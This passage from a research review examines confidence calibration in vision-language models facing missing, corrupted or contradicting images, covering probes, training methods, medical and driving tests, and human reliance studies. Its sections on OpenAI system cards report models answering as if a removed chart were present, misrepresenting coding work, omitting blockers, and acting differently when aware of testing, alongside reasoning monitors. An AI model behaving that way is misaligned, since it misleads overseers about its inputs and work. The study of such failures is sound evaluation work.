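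The results on Math-Vision, a set of competition problems, fit this reading. Covering part of the image lowered confidence by 0.24 before training and by 1.13 afterwards, on a scale where the paper's examples run from about 15 to 17. Pixelating the image slightly raised confidence before training and lowered it by 0.86 afterwards. On clean images, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59. But ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, and a 3-point rise in accuracy is more than enough to explain that drop. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its mean confidence on clean images stayed near 88%. The paper's headline gain of 8.8% is in accuracy and comes from a larger system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro also checks the answers.

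*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to state lower confidence when there is more noise over the object a question is about. Software finds and outlines that object, such as a steak on a plate. The researchers choose a confidence label $c$ between 0 and 100% and add noise to the object alone, with the number of noise steps proportional to $100 - c$. They then train the model to state $c$. In a further round, they train it to prefer $c$ to $100 - c$.

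The confidence label is based on the amount of noise added to the image, and no one checked it against accuracy. An image of a steak with 30% of the maximum noise gets a label of 70%, although a model might still recognise the steak every time. A model could therefore learn the labels perfectly and remain miscalibrated.

The method nevertheless lowered ECE for all four open models on every part of two benchmarks about objects in photographs. InternVL2-8B's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.129 on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Both Qwen models still had calibration errors between 0.37 and 0.44 after training. Putting the noise over the whole image instead of the object did not help. This is consistent with Vankadaru and DuTell's finding that, when an image conflicts with learned expectation, blurring the contradicting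 object matters far more than changing an equal area elsewhere.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* presents LIM, a method that fills in an internal representation of a missing image. LIM substantially improved accuracy and calibration on text-only inputs. It doesn't signal that the image is missing, so an overseer would need a separate check for that.

### A probe that compares real and black images

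Training a probe leaves the model's answers unchanged. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. They do this for the same question with the real image and with a black image of the same size. They then train a small network to predict from the real-image activations whether the model's answer will be right.

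An ordinary probe learns only from right and wrong labels. This one also has a ranking penalty, which applies to questions that the model answered correctly:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (\hat{p}_{\text{real}} - \hat{p}_{\text{black}})\bigr).$$

The two $\hat{p}$ values are the probe's confidence with the real and the black image, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap with no penalty. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the probe gives 0.80 and 0.75, the penalty is 0.15. The loss also includes a Brier term. Once trained, the probe uses only the real image, so it adds almost no computation per answer.

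The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. More than half of the about 30,500 test questions came from datasets not used in training, including medical images, financial charts and university-level problems. The results in the table are averages over five open models.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.380 | 0.557 |
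| Asking the model how sure it is | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Same probe design, right and wrong labels only | 0.093 | 0.766 |
| Larger probe that reads every layer | 0.083 | 0.749 |
| Probe with the black-image comparison | 0.071 | 0.786 |

Most of the improvement over asking the model for its confidence comes from using a probe at all. The comparison with black images adds about 2 points of AUROC over the matched probe, or 3 points if one removes only the ranking penalty. The method with this comparison also gave the most accurate confidence on questions where the image hardly affected the model's behaviour. The gain was smallest on POPE.

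Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the gap between real and black images a proxy for visual grounding. This proxy could be misleading when the image conflicts with text or expectation. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that evidence from the image persists inside a model even when the model answers against it. An image of a blue banana should therefore produce a large gap whether the model answers "blue" or "yellow". A probe that has learned to associate visual information with correct answers could assign high confidence to either one.

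Probes can also determine when a model should abstain. The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline useless images also declined more valid ones. ReFrain, a method from Zhang's *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), is designed to avoid this. It applies a linear probe to the scores for the first output token and replaces rejected answers with "none of the above", leaving all others unchanged. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it abstained on 74% of unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers, while a competing fine-tuning method abstained on 65% and lost 62. On a separate set of questions, ReFrain's abstention rate was 66%, with no correct answers lost.

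### Whether confidence depends on the written description

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tests in three ways whether a model's confidence score depends on the text it generates beforehand, in which it describes the image and reasons from that description.

The study's replacement test keeps the image and question fixed and swaps one part of the written trace for an alternative. The researchers measure how much the swap changes the probabilities of the possible confidence scores, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. They treat values up to 0.1 as no real change. For Qwen3-VL-4B, swapping the visual description left confidence unchanged by this standard in about 40% of cases before training with VL-Calibration and in 82–90% after. The share rose from 18–23% to 34–48% when the reasoning was swapped, and from 58–72% to 78–89% when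 the answer was swapped. Training had a much smaller effect on the result for visual descriptions in the 8-billion-parameter model.

They then hid the trace from the model when it stated its confidence. Hiding up to 75% of the tokens lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of them raised it again. They also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" and measured confidence just before and after each one. Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 79% of cases for the original 4-billion-parameter model and in 49% after training, and it did not fall consistently in either model. In one example, the original model wrote six such phrases, gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

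The study turns these tests into two trajectory-grounding scores, both based on the expected confidence

$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\,P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability that the model states the score $c$. TGS-self is $\mu$ with the model's own trace visible minus $\mu$ with the trace hidden. It is positive if seeing the trace raises confidence, and negative if hiding it does. TGS-pair uses traces written by another model. One version is correct, and the other has a single error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The score is $\mu$ for the correct version minus $\mu$ for the flawed one, averaged over the three kinds of error.

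| Average over ten benchmarks | 4B, before | 4B, after VL-Calibration | 8B, before | 8B, after VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model has an ECE of only 0.081, but an error in the trace lowers its confidence by an average of only 6.5 percentage points. Errors in the visual description have the least effect. TGS-self is negative at both model sizes, but at 4 billion parameters the 95% interval runs from −0.037 to 0.013, so the score could be zero. At 8 billion the interval runs from −0.029 to −0.005, entirely below zero. The small drop in TGS-pair at 4 billion parameters could also be chance.

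### What a defender of outcome calibration could reply

One defense of this training is that it brings stated confidence much closer to the chance that the answer is right, which is what stated confidence is supposed to match. AUROC also rose from 0.56 to 0.77 for the larger model, so the model is not just repeating its average accuracy. It may estimate its chance of being right directly from the image, the question and the answer, which all stay visible when the trace is hidden, without needing the trace itself.

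The replacement test is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers asked for alternative descriptions that were still true to the image and led to the same answer. Confidence should stay the same when one accurate description replaces another. The results for swapped answers are harder to excuse, though some swaps may have replaced one wrong answer with another, and a good judge would give both low confidence.

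TGS-pair uses real errors, but they are small. The median edit to a visual description changes 1.6% of its words, and an independent model identified the flawed version only 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still correct, so a model that has seen the image could reasonably remain confident in that answer.

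These replies work better for a single overall score than for VL-Calibration. Its visual score is meant to rate the description, so it should fall when the description is false, regardless of the answer, but it hardly moved in the test on the visual part. The DynaMath result shows that confidence depends on whether there is an image, which is a weaker property than depending on what the image shows.

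On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, VL-Calibration did not improve AUROC at either model size (0.62 to 0.61, and 0.61 to 0.60). ECE got slightly worse in the smaller model and better in the larger one. These results would make sense if the model had mostly learned how hard certain kinds of mathematics problem are, which is close to the study's own explanation. Confidence of that kind would be a poor guide when the image and text conflict, because a question about the colour of a van looks easy even when the caption is false.

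### Which methods researchers tested on conflicts

None of the training or probing studies measured confidence when supplied text contradicts the image. Their tests covered these inputs:

| Method | Confidence signal | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Stated number | Text only, some of it with evidence removed |
| Xiao and colleagues | Two stated numbers | Ordinary visual problems, and problems with the image removed |
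| Du and colleagues | Token probability | Ordinary visual problems, and damaged images |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stated number | Questions about objects, their attributes and relations |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Probe | Ordinary photographs, medical images, charts and university-level problems |

POPE's adversarial questions are the closest test of conflict between an image and learned expectation, because a model may expect a fork beside a plate that has none. But no one checked what each model expected without the image, so the share of real conflicts is unknown. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* has the closest test for supplied text. It inserts a false visual detail into the trace, so that the text contradicts the image, and confidence barely falls. However, the false text takes the place of the model's own description, and a model may treat a user's caption differently.

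Good results with missing or damaged images may not carry over to contradictions. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained far less often when evidence was contradictory than when it was deleted. Repeated sampling also looks unreliable for detecting mismatches between image and question. After correcting for answer length, Wang and colleagues found that the sampled scores still detected mismatches on only one of three newer models, though few of those mismatches were contradictions. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gives models the option to abstain when there are conflicts across images, sound and text, and describes calibrated abstention in that setting as previously unexplored.

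A direct test could use the examples with which Deng and colleagues trained models against text bias, since these include questions with false text and known answers. Adding the Brier reward to that training would encourage a model to lower its confidence when the text is false. The test would then compare the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy on new conflicts, preferably of a kind absent from training.

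## Tests of released products, medical imaging and driving

OpenAI has tested several of its released models for a failure much like the mirages Asadi and colleagues describe. The test removes every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measures how often a model responds as if it could still answer instead of reporting that the image is missing. It does not record the model's confidence.

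### Charts removed from the question

OpenAI first published results in its GPT-5 system card, a safety report from August 2025. The company classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 9% of those from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained the newer model for this situation. It set tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not complete them. In some, the user asked about an image that OpenAI had removed. Others were browsing tasks in which the tool returned errors, or coding tasks that lacked something essential, such as network access.

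| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, coding | 47% | 17% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench, which other researchers built, covers a wider range of underspecified and unanswerable questions. The gain on that benchmark was only 9 points. A developer can therefore train a model to flag a missing image, but this model had not learned to detect missing information in general.

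The improvement also did not last. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and split the missing-chart test by output format. Strict prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", while lenient prompts left more room for explanation. The table gives the rate of deceptive responses.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
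| Missing charts, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts of a kind that had elicited deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Sample of real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The August card gave one figure per model without separating the formats, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 came from the model rather than the test.

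OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result partly to the strict formats, saying that the model followed format instructions when they conflicted with the need to abstain. The figures support this as a partial explanation. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate rose by about 55 points with strict formats and 20 with lenient ones, so something other than the format also made GPT-5.2 more willing to answer. GPT-5.1 was just as likely to answer under either format, so the format mattered only because GPT-5.2 responded to it differently.

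### What an attempted answer measures

OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Suppose a prompt asks for the number of lines in a missing chart and requires an integer, and the model replies "3". The reply is deceptive under this definition if the model's written reasoning noted that there was no chart. If the reasoning instead described three lines, the reply represents it accurately, and the failure is a mirage. The December test counts attempted answers, so its rate can include both deception and mirages.

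The rate doesn't measure calibration, because OpenAI did not compare a confidence signal with accuracy. A model that answered "3" and gave that answer a 5% chance of being right might be perfectly calibrated and would still fail. A model that declined every question about a chart would pass with a rate of 0%, so readers also need the model's accuracy when the charts are present to interpret the result.

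The required format clearly accounts for part of GPT-5.2's result, but the failure can still cause harm. Programs that pass a model's output to other software often require a number or a fixed set of fields. If the image fails to load, the program receives a well-formed number with no sign of a problem. Token probabilities may not help, since the developer on OpenAI's forum could not get them with a fixed output structure. An obvious precaution is to add a value meaning "no image" to the format, though OpenAI's test doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 would use it.

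The figure for real traffic comes from a different method, an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. One of its categories is a final answer more confident than the reasoning behind it. That would catch the kind of failure Yan and colleagues found, where a model identified a flaw but left it out of its answer. Because the monitor compares the answer with the reasoning and not with the truth, it would miss overconfidence that appears in both the reasoning and the answer.

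In August, OpenAI estimated from an internal dataset that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and that 81% of its flags were correct. If deception was more common in that dataset than in ordinary traffic, a larger share of the flags in ordinary traffic would be false alarms.

GPT-5.2's overall rate fell to 1.6% even though its missing-chart rate rose, which is possible if such requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 had a missing image and a strict format, an 88.8% failure rate on those requests would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. An average over real traffic helps estimate how often users encounter deception, but it hides a severe failure on rare inputs, as expected calibration error (ECE) did in the worked example.

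### What replaced the missing-chart test

OpenAI's system cards for later models no longer report the missing-chart test among their deception results. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies for deceptive behaviour. This method is closer to ordinary use than a benchmark with deleted images, but lost uploads will affect the result only as often as they occur in those conversations.

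OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used a similar method and found some rates higher and others lower than for GPT-5.4. Fabricated facts were among the rates that rose, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flagged cases were false positives caused by the removal of personal details from the conversations.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) returned to purpose-built tests, one on coding and one in which a search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and misrepresented its coding work four times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so users of those products would probably see lower rates.

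The search test is a poor substitute for the missing-chart test. GPT-5.2 had a rate of only 9.1% with a broken browsing tool but at least 54% with missing charts. One possible reason is that the broken tool returned an error message, whereas the only sign of a missing image may be the question that refers to it. The card's vision tests are no substitute either, since they check whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images.

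OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which could include overstating confidence, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Flags for concealed uncertainty were among those that were less frequent for Astra. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.8% in the original traffic. If a model conceals uncertainty less often when it recognises a test, the simulation will underestimate how often it does so in real work.

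In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month earlier, both include a test called "Blocker Deception".

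A missing file is like a missing image because the request assumes something the model doesn't have. But the finding concerns what the model reported, and a model could omit the obstacle from its reply even if its internal confidence had fallen. Either way, the overseer gets no warning. As with GPT-5.2, a newer model did worse on a kind of missing input that OpenAI had already worked on. A company that relies on a model to report missing inputs would be wise to retest it after every update.

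### Calibration on medical scans

The same problem can arise in medical questions when information about the patient is missing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 (96.6% against 94.5%) on the physician-agreed part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations, but was worse at asking for more information when some might be missing. These results measure the quality of written replies and do not test how the model interprets scans.

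*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, the April 2026 study, tested calibration on medical images using eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. It pooled three sets of questions, which mostly asked for the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ or the abnormality. Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and used the level of agreement as the measure of confidence.

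| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56% | 86% | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 94% | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 95% | 30 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 81% | 19 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43% | 64% | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47% | 75% | 28 |

These figures suggest that asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to catch its errors. Even if every correct answer from Qwen3-VL-8B had perfect agreement, its wrong answers would need an average agreement of about 86% to produce the overall mean, so the model must often have repeated the same wrong answer.

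The gap was larger on open-ended questions than on those with a fixed set of answers. Several prompt changes, including asking for written reasoning and warning about penalties for wrong answers, did not consistently help. The exception was asking for several candidate answers with a confidence for each. On open-ended questions, this lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.42 to 0.36, averaged over the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

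A simple correction after the answer did far better. Platt scaling converts a raw confidence $c$ into

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(ac + d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the constants $a$ and $d$ come from answers already marked right or wrong. It reduced the same ECE from 0.42 to 0.04. The study prefers a stricter version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin, because an overconfident model puts nearly all its answers into the top few ordinary bins. By that measure the error fell from 0.42 to 0.10.

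Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling does not change how answers rank by confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination. For Qwen3-VL-8B on questions with fixed answers, agreement had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, before and after Platt scaling. A hospital that sent the answers with the lowest confidence to a radiologist would send the same ones with or without the scaling.

To change the order, the researchers added a second signal, a hallucination score $h$. It comes from ten answers to the original scan and ten to a slightly altered copy, and it is higher when a comparison of the two sets suggests that the answer isn't grounded in the image. The corrected confidence is then

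$$\hat{p} = \sigma(ac + bh + d),$$

where $b$ was zero or negative in all 160 fits, so a higher hallucination score never raised confidence. For illustration, take $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $d = -1$. Two answers with a raw confidence of 0.9 would get 65% if $h$ is 0.2 and 33% if $h$ is 1.5.

The second signal raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. Among the mid-sized models, InternVL3-8B improved most on open-ended questions, with the AUROC of its stated confidence rising from 0.61 to 0.74. The gains were inconsistent on questions with fixed answers, where the probability margin between "yes" and "no" was a more useful second signal. Most of the benefit required only 10 to 25 marked answers, and it levelled off at 100 to 200.

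The hallucination score needs 20 extra answers per question, which *Just how sure are you?* counts as a drawback. The size of this drawback depends on how much the model writes. On open-ended questions, the extra answers averaged 8 tokens each, so 20 of them came to about 162 tokens, compared with 40 for one answer with a stated confidence. With written reasoning, ten answers would take about 1,450 tokens.

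The study supports correcting these models' confidence before relying on it, but its results can't be applied directly to clinical use. Naming the plane of a scan is a much narrower task than writing a diagnosis, and two of the three question sets cover only X-ray, CT and MRI. The models were also general-purpose. Specialised training might not fix their calibration, because earlier work cited in the study found that further training on radiology data improved accuracy but often made calibration worse.

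### Misleading histories and earlier reports

In a hospital, a scan usually comes with a referral, a medical history or an earlier report. The medical calibration study used questions about scans without such text, so its figures do not measure calibration when the text is wrong.

How a model should use text depends on the kind of text. A note that a patient fell yesterday makes a rib fracture more likely, and a model should take it into account, especially if the X-ray is blurred. An earlier report that says "rib fracture" states the answer directly, but it may be out of date because the fracture has healed. If a clear new scan then shows no fracture, the model can be highly confident that there is none and should mention the change. If the earlier report belongs to another patient, the disagreement suggests an error in the record.

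A correction fitted to ordinary cases could fail on these inputs. Suppose Platt scaling maps a raw confidence of 0.94 to 61%, in line with the average confidence and accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B. If a false report lowers accuracy to 30% while raw confidence stays at 0.94, the corrected confidence will still be 61%. Temperature scaling had the same weakness in Ferdous's experiments with dark photographs.

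The hallucination score might not help either. It measures changes in the answer when the scan changes slightly. A model that copies "rib fracture" from an earlier report will probably give that answer for both versions of the scan, so the score would be low and the fitted rule would treat the copied answer as reliable. Comparing answers with and without the report would be a more direct check, although Basavaraj and Chandel found that a similar check rejects many correct answers when the image is poor.

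OpenAI tested whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning by having GPT-5.4 answer health questions with missing evidence, sometimes with a hint. In the cases that OpenAI inspected by hand, the reasoning clearly discussed using the hint, but the hint had not made the diagnosis more accurate. This suggests that written reasoning can sometimes show an overseer where a diagnosis came from. However, the test did not measure confidence, and an unhelpful hint is different from a false report.

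An experimenter could measure the effect of misleading text by showing a model the same scan with a correct history, a false history and no history, and recording its accuracy and confidence each time. If the test left out blurred scans or correct histories, a model that ignored all text would look ideal, even though a radiologist would be right to use the history when a scan is unclear.

### Questions about the road with damaged or missing camera images

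*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test similar to OpenAI's, but with partly damaged images as well as missing ones. Twelve vision-language models answered 20,498 questions about what was on the road, what it would do next and how the car should respond. They answered them with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, darkness and camera failure, and with no image at all.

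The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or clues in the question, especially when the images were damaged or missing. Unbalanced test data helped hide this. For example, if 90% of the cars in a test set are driving straight ahead, a model can score 90% by always answering "going ahead". If it always states 90% confidence, it will also be perfectly calibrated on average. But it will be wrong about every car that turns, where the image contradicts the expectation and the answer matters most to the driver.

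The models could detect corrupted images but reported them only when asked directly. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern with hidden flaws in other images. A driving system could therefore ask the model about image quality before each question, but false alarms could be a problem, as they were in He and Chen's test.

The driving test measures answers and whether models acknowledge a problem, so it does not show how far confidence falls as images get worse. The models answered questions about recorded scenes and did not control a car. A vehicle may combine several cameras with radar or other sensors, and could detect a dead camera without using a language model. The results are more relevant to systems that use a vision-language model to explain or choose a manoeuvre, because a fluent explanation would not reveal that the camera had failed.

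## How people use a model's stated confidence

In experiments on reliance, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they accept. A warning that lowers acceptance of wrong answers may also lower acceptance of right ones, so the important measure is the difference between the two acceptance rates. None of these experiments measured how people used a model's report when an image conflicted with supplied text or learned expectation. Applying their results to such conflicts is therefore an inference, even where the experiment used images.

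### What readers infer from the wording

People who see only a model's text have to guess its confidence from how it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this on questions without images. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the information in the probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

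In a second experiment with 179 people, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed this wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When the analysis included only ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates a model whose wording reflects its probability, but no participant used such a model.

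Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the probability. Most lacked the expertise to improve on an answer they doubted. When they replaced the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. An overseer who can open the image can check a doubtful answer against it, so doubt may be more useful to them than it was to these participants.

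Small differences in phrasing greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". Reliance differed by 16 percentage points even between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure".

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the first-person wording "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. The paper's own experiment compared ways of displaying uncertainty. It gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, without images, along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

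People agreed with the model about as often when they saw one overall uncertainty score (66%) as when they saw none (67%). Shading each uncertain word raised agreement to 73%. Scores for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged but made people check less: link clicks fell from 56% to 32% of questions, and web searches from 34% to 25%. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that overconfident scores explain part of this. More detail about uncertainty can evidently make people check less, perhaps because looking at it feels like checking.

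Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 whether they were given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or none. The AI's certainty had a small effect on their confidence, which averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low.

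### Learning to discount an overconfident model

With enough feedback, people can correct for a model that always overstates its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch a one-second animation of coloured dots, read an AI's judgement of which colour had more, and decide whether the AI was right. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. Participants learned the outcome after each of 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers.

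This worked because the confidence values, though too high, were still much lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Someone who knew the best cut-off would have been right 97% of the time, so participants only had to find it. No cut-off would help with a model that states 90% confidence on conflicts whether it is right or wrong.

In another version of the experiment, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that version, 44% of participants were at most 60% accurate in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other versions. A short false caption could cause a similar reversal by making a model more confident in a wrong answer than in most right ones. Reviewers at work would also have fewer chances to learn this than the participants did, because conflicts are uncommon and nobody tells them the right answer after every report.

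### Reading a report without seeing the picture

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the study closest to an overseer's situation. It uses a puzzle in which a person knows the target pattern and tells a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. Only the model can see the pieces. Several may fit a request for "the pink piece", and the model often just repeats the request in its reply.

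The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the model had chosen the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 |
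| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Hedges helped further, but the researchers had used an answer key, which no real system has, to put them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones.

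In the version a developer could build, the model hedged when its stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely. This predicted errors poorly, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, barely above the 64% error rate for all moves. Hedging also reduced acceptance of right moves from 87% to 49%. Because a hedge lowers trust in right and wrong moves alike, its value depends on how well it singles out the wrong ones.

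A separate test of the models suggests why it may be hard to tell when a model should hedge in a conflict. When Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the intended one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models tended to move their belief to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the candidates. Similarly, if a model is sure of "parrot", a rule that hedges only when the model is uncertain would not apply.

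The precise description might not help in a conflict either. Participants in the puzzle knew which piece they wanted, but an overseer who reads "The van is white" usually has no other information about the van. The sentence is the same whether the photograph shows a white van or a blue one.

If the overseer has also read the caption, the report can even look like confirmation. Suppose they think the caption has an 80% chance of being right and the model a 90% chance. If both say "white" and the overseer treats them as independent, the probability becomes

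$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.97.$$

But if the model copied the caption, its report adds no evidence, so the probability is still 80% and the overseer has counted the caption twice.

### Clinicians who can inspect the scan

Professionals who see the image can also misuse a model's predictions. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. Clinicians can therefore trust AI too little as well as too much, and a display that only made them more sceptical could lose the benefit of good advice.

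Most experiments have looked for automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The clearest estimate comes from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

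| Experience | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, these radiologists faced a kind of modality conflict, since the suggestion supported one rating and the mammogram another. Many followed the suggestion even though they could see the image. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the study compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving the ratings. A deployed system might also be wrong far less often than the suggestions in the study, which were wrong 12 times in 40.

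Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. The stated source of the advice may also matter little. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a person.

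A randomised study in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had more reassuring results. The model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Following a wrong prediction turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in 12 readings, while 477 readings went from incorrect without the AI to correct with it.

The harm was rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong. In 93 readings the pathologist's diagnosis matched the model's wrong prediction, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without it. That leaves at most 39 readings in which a pathologist who had been right received a wrong prediction. In 12 of these, or at least 30%, the pathologist switched to the wrong diagnosis. The two experiments therefore differ less in how people responded to wrong predictions than in how often they received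 them. A model that does well on ordinary scans may still be wrong on most scans that conflict with the accompanying text or with expectation.

### Blind users who cannot check by sight

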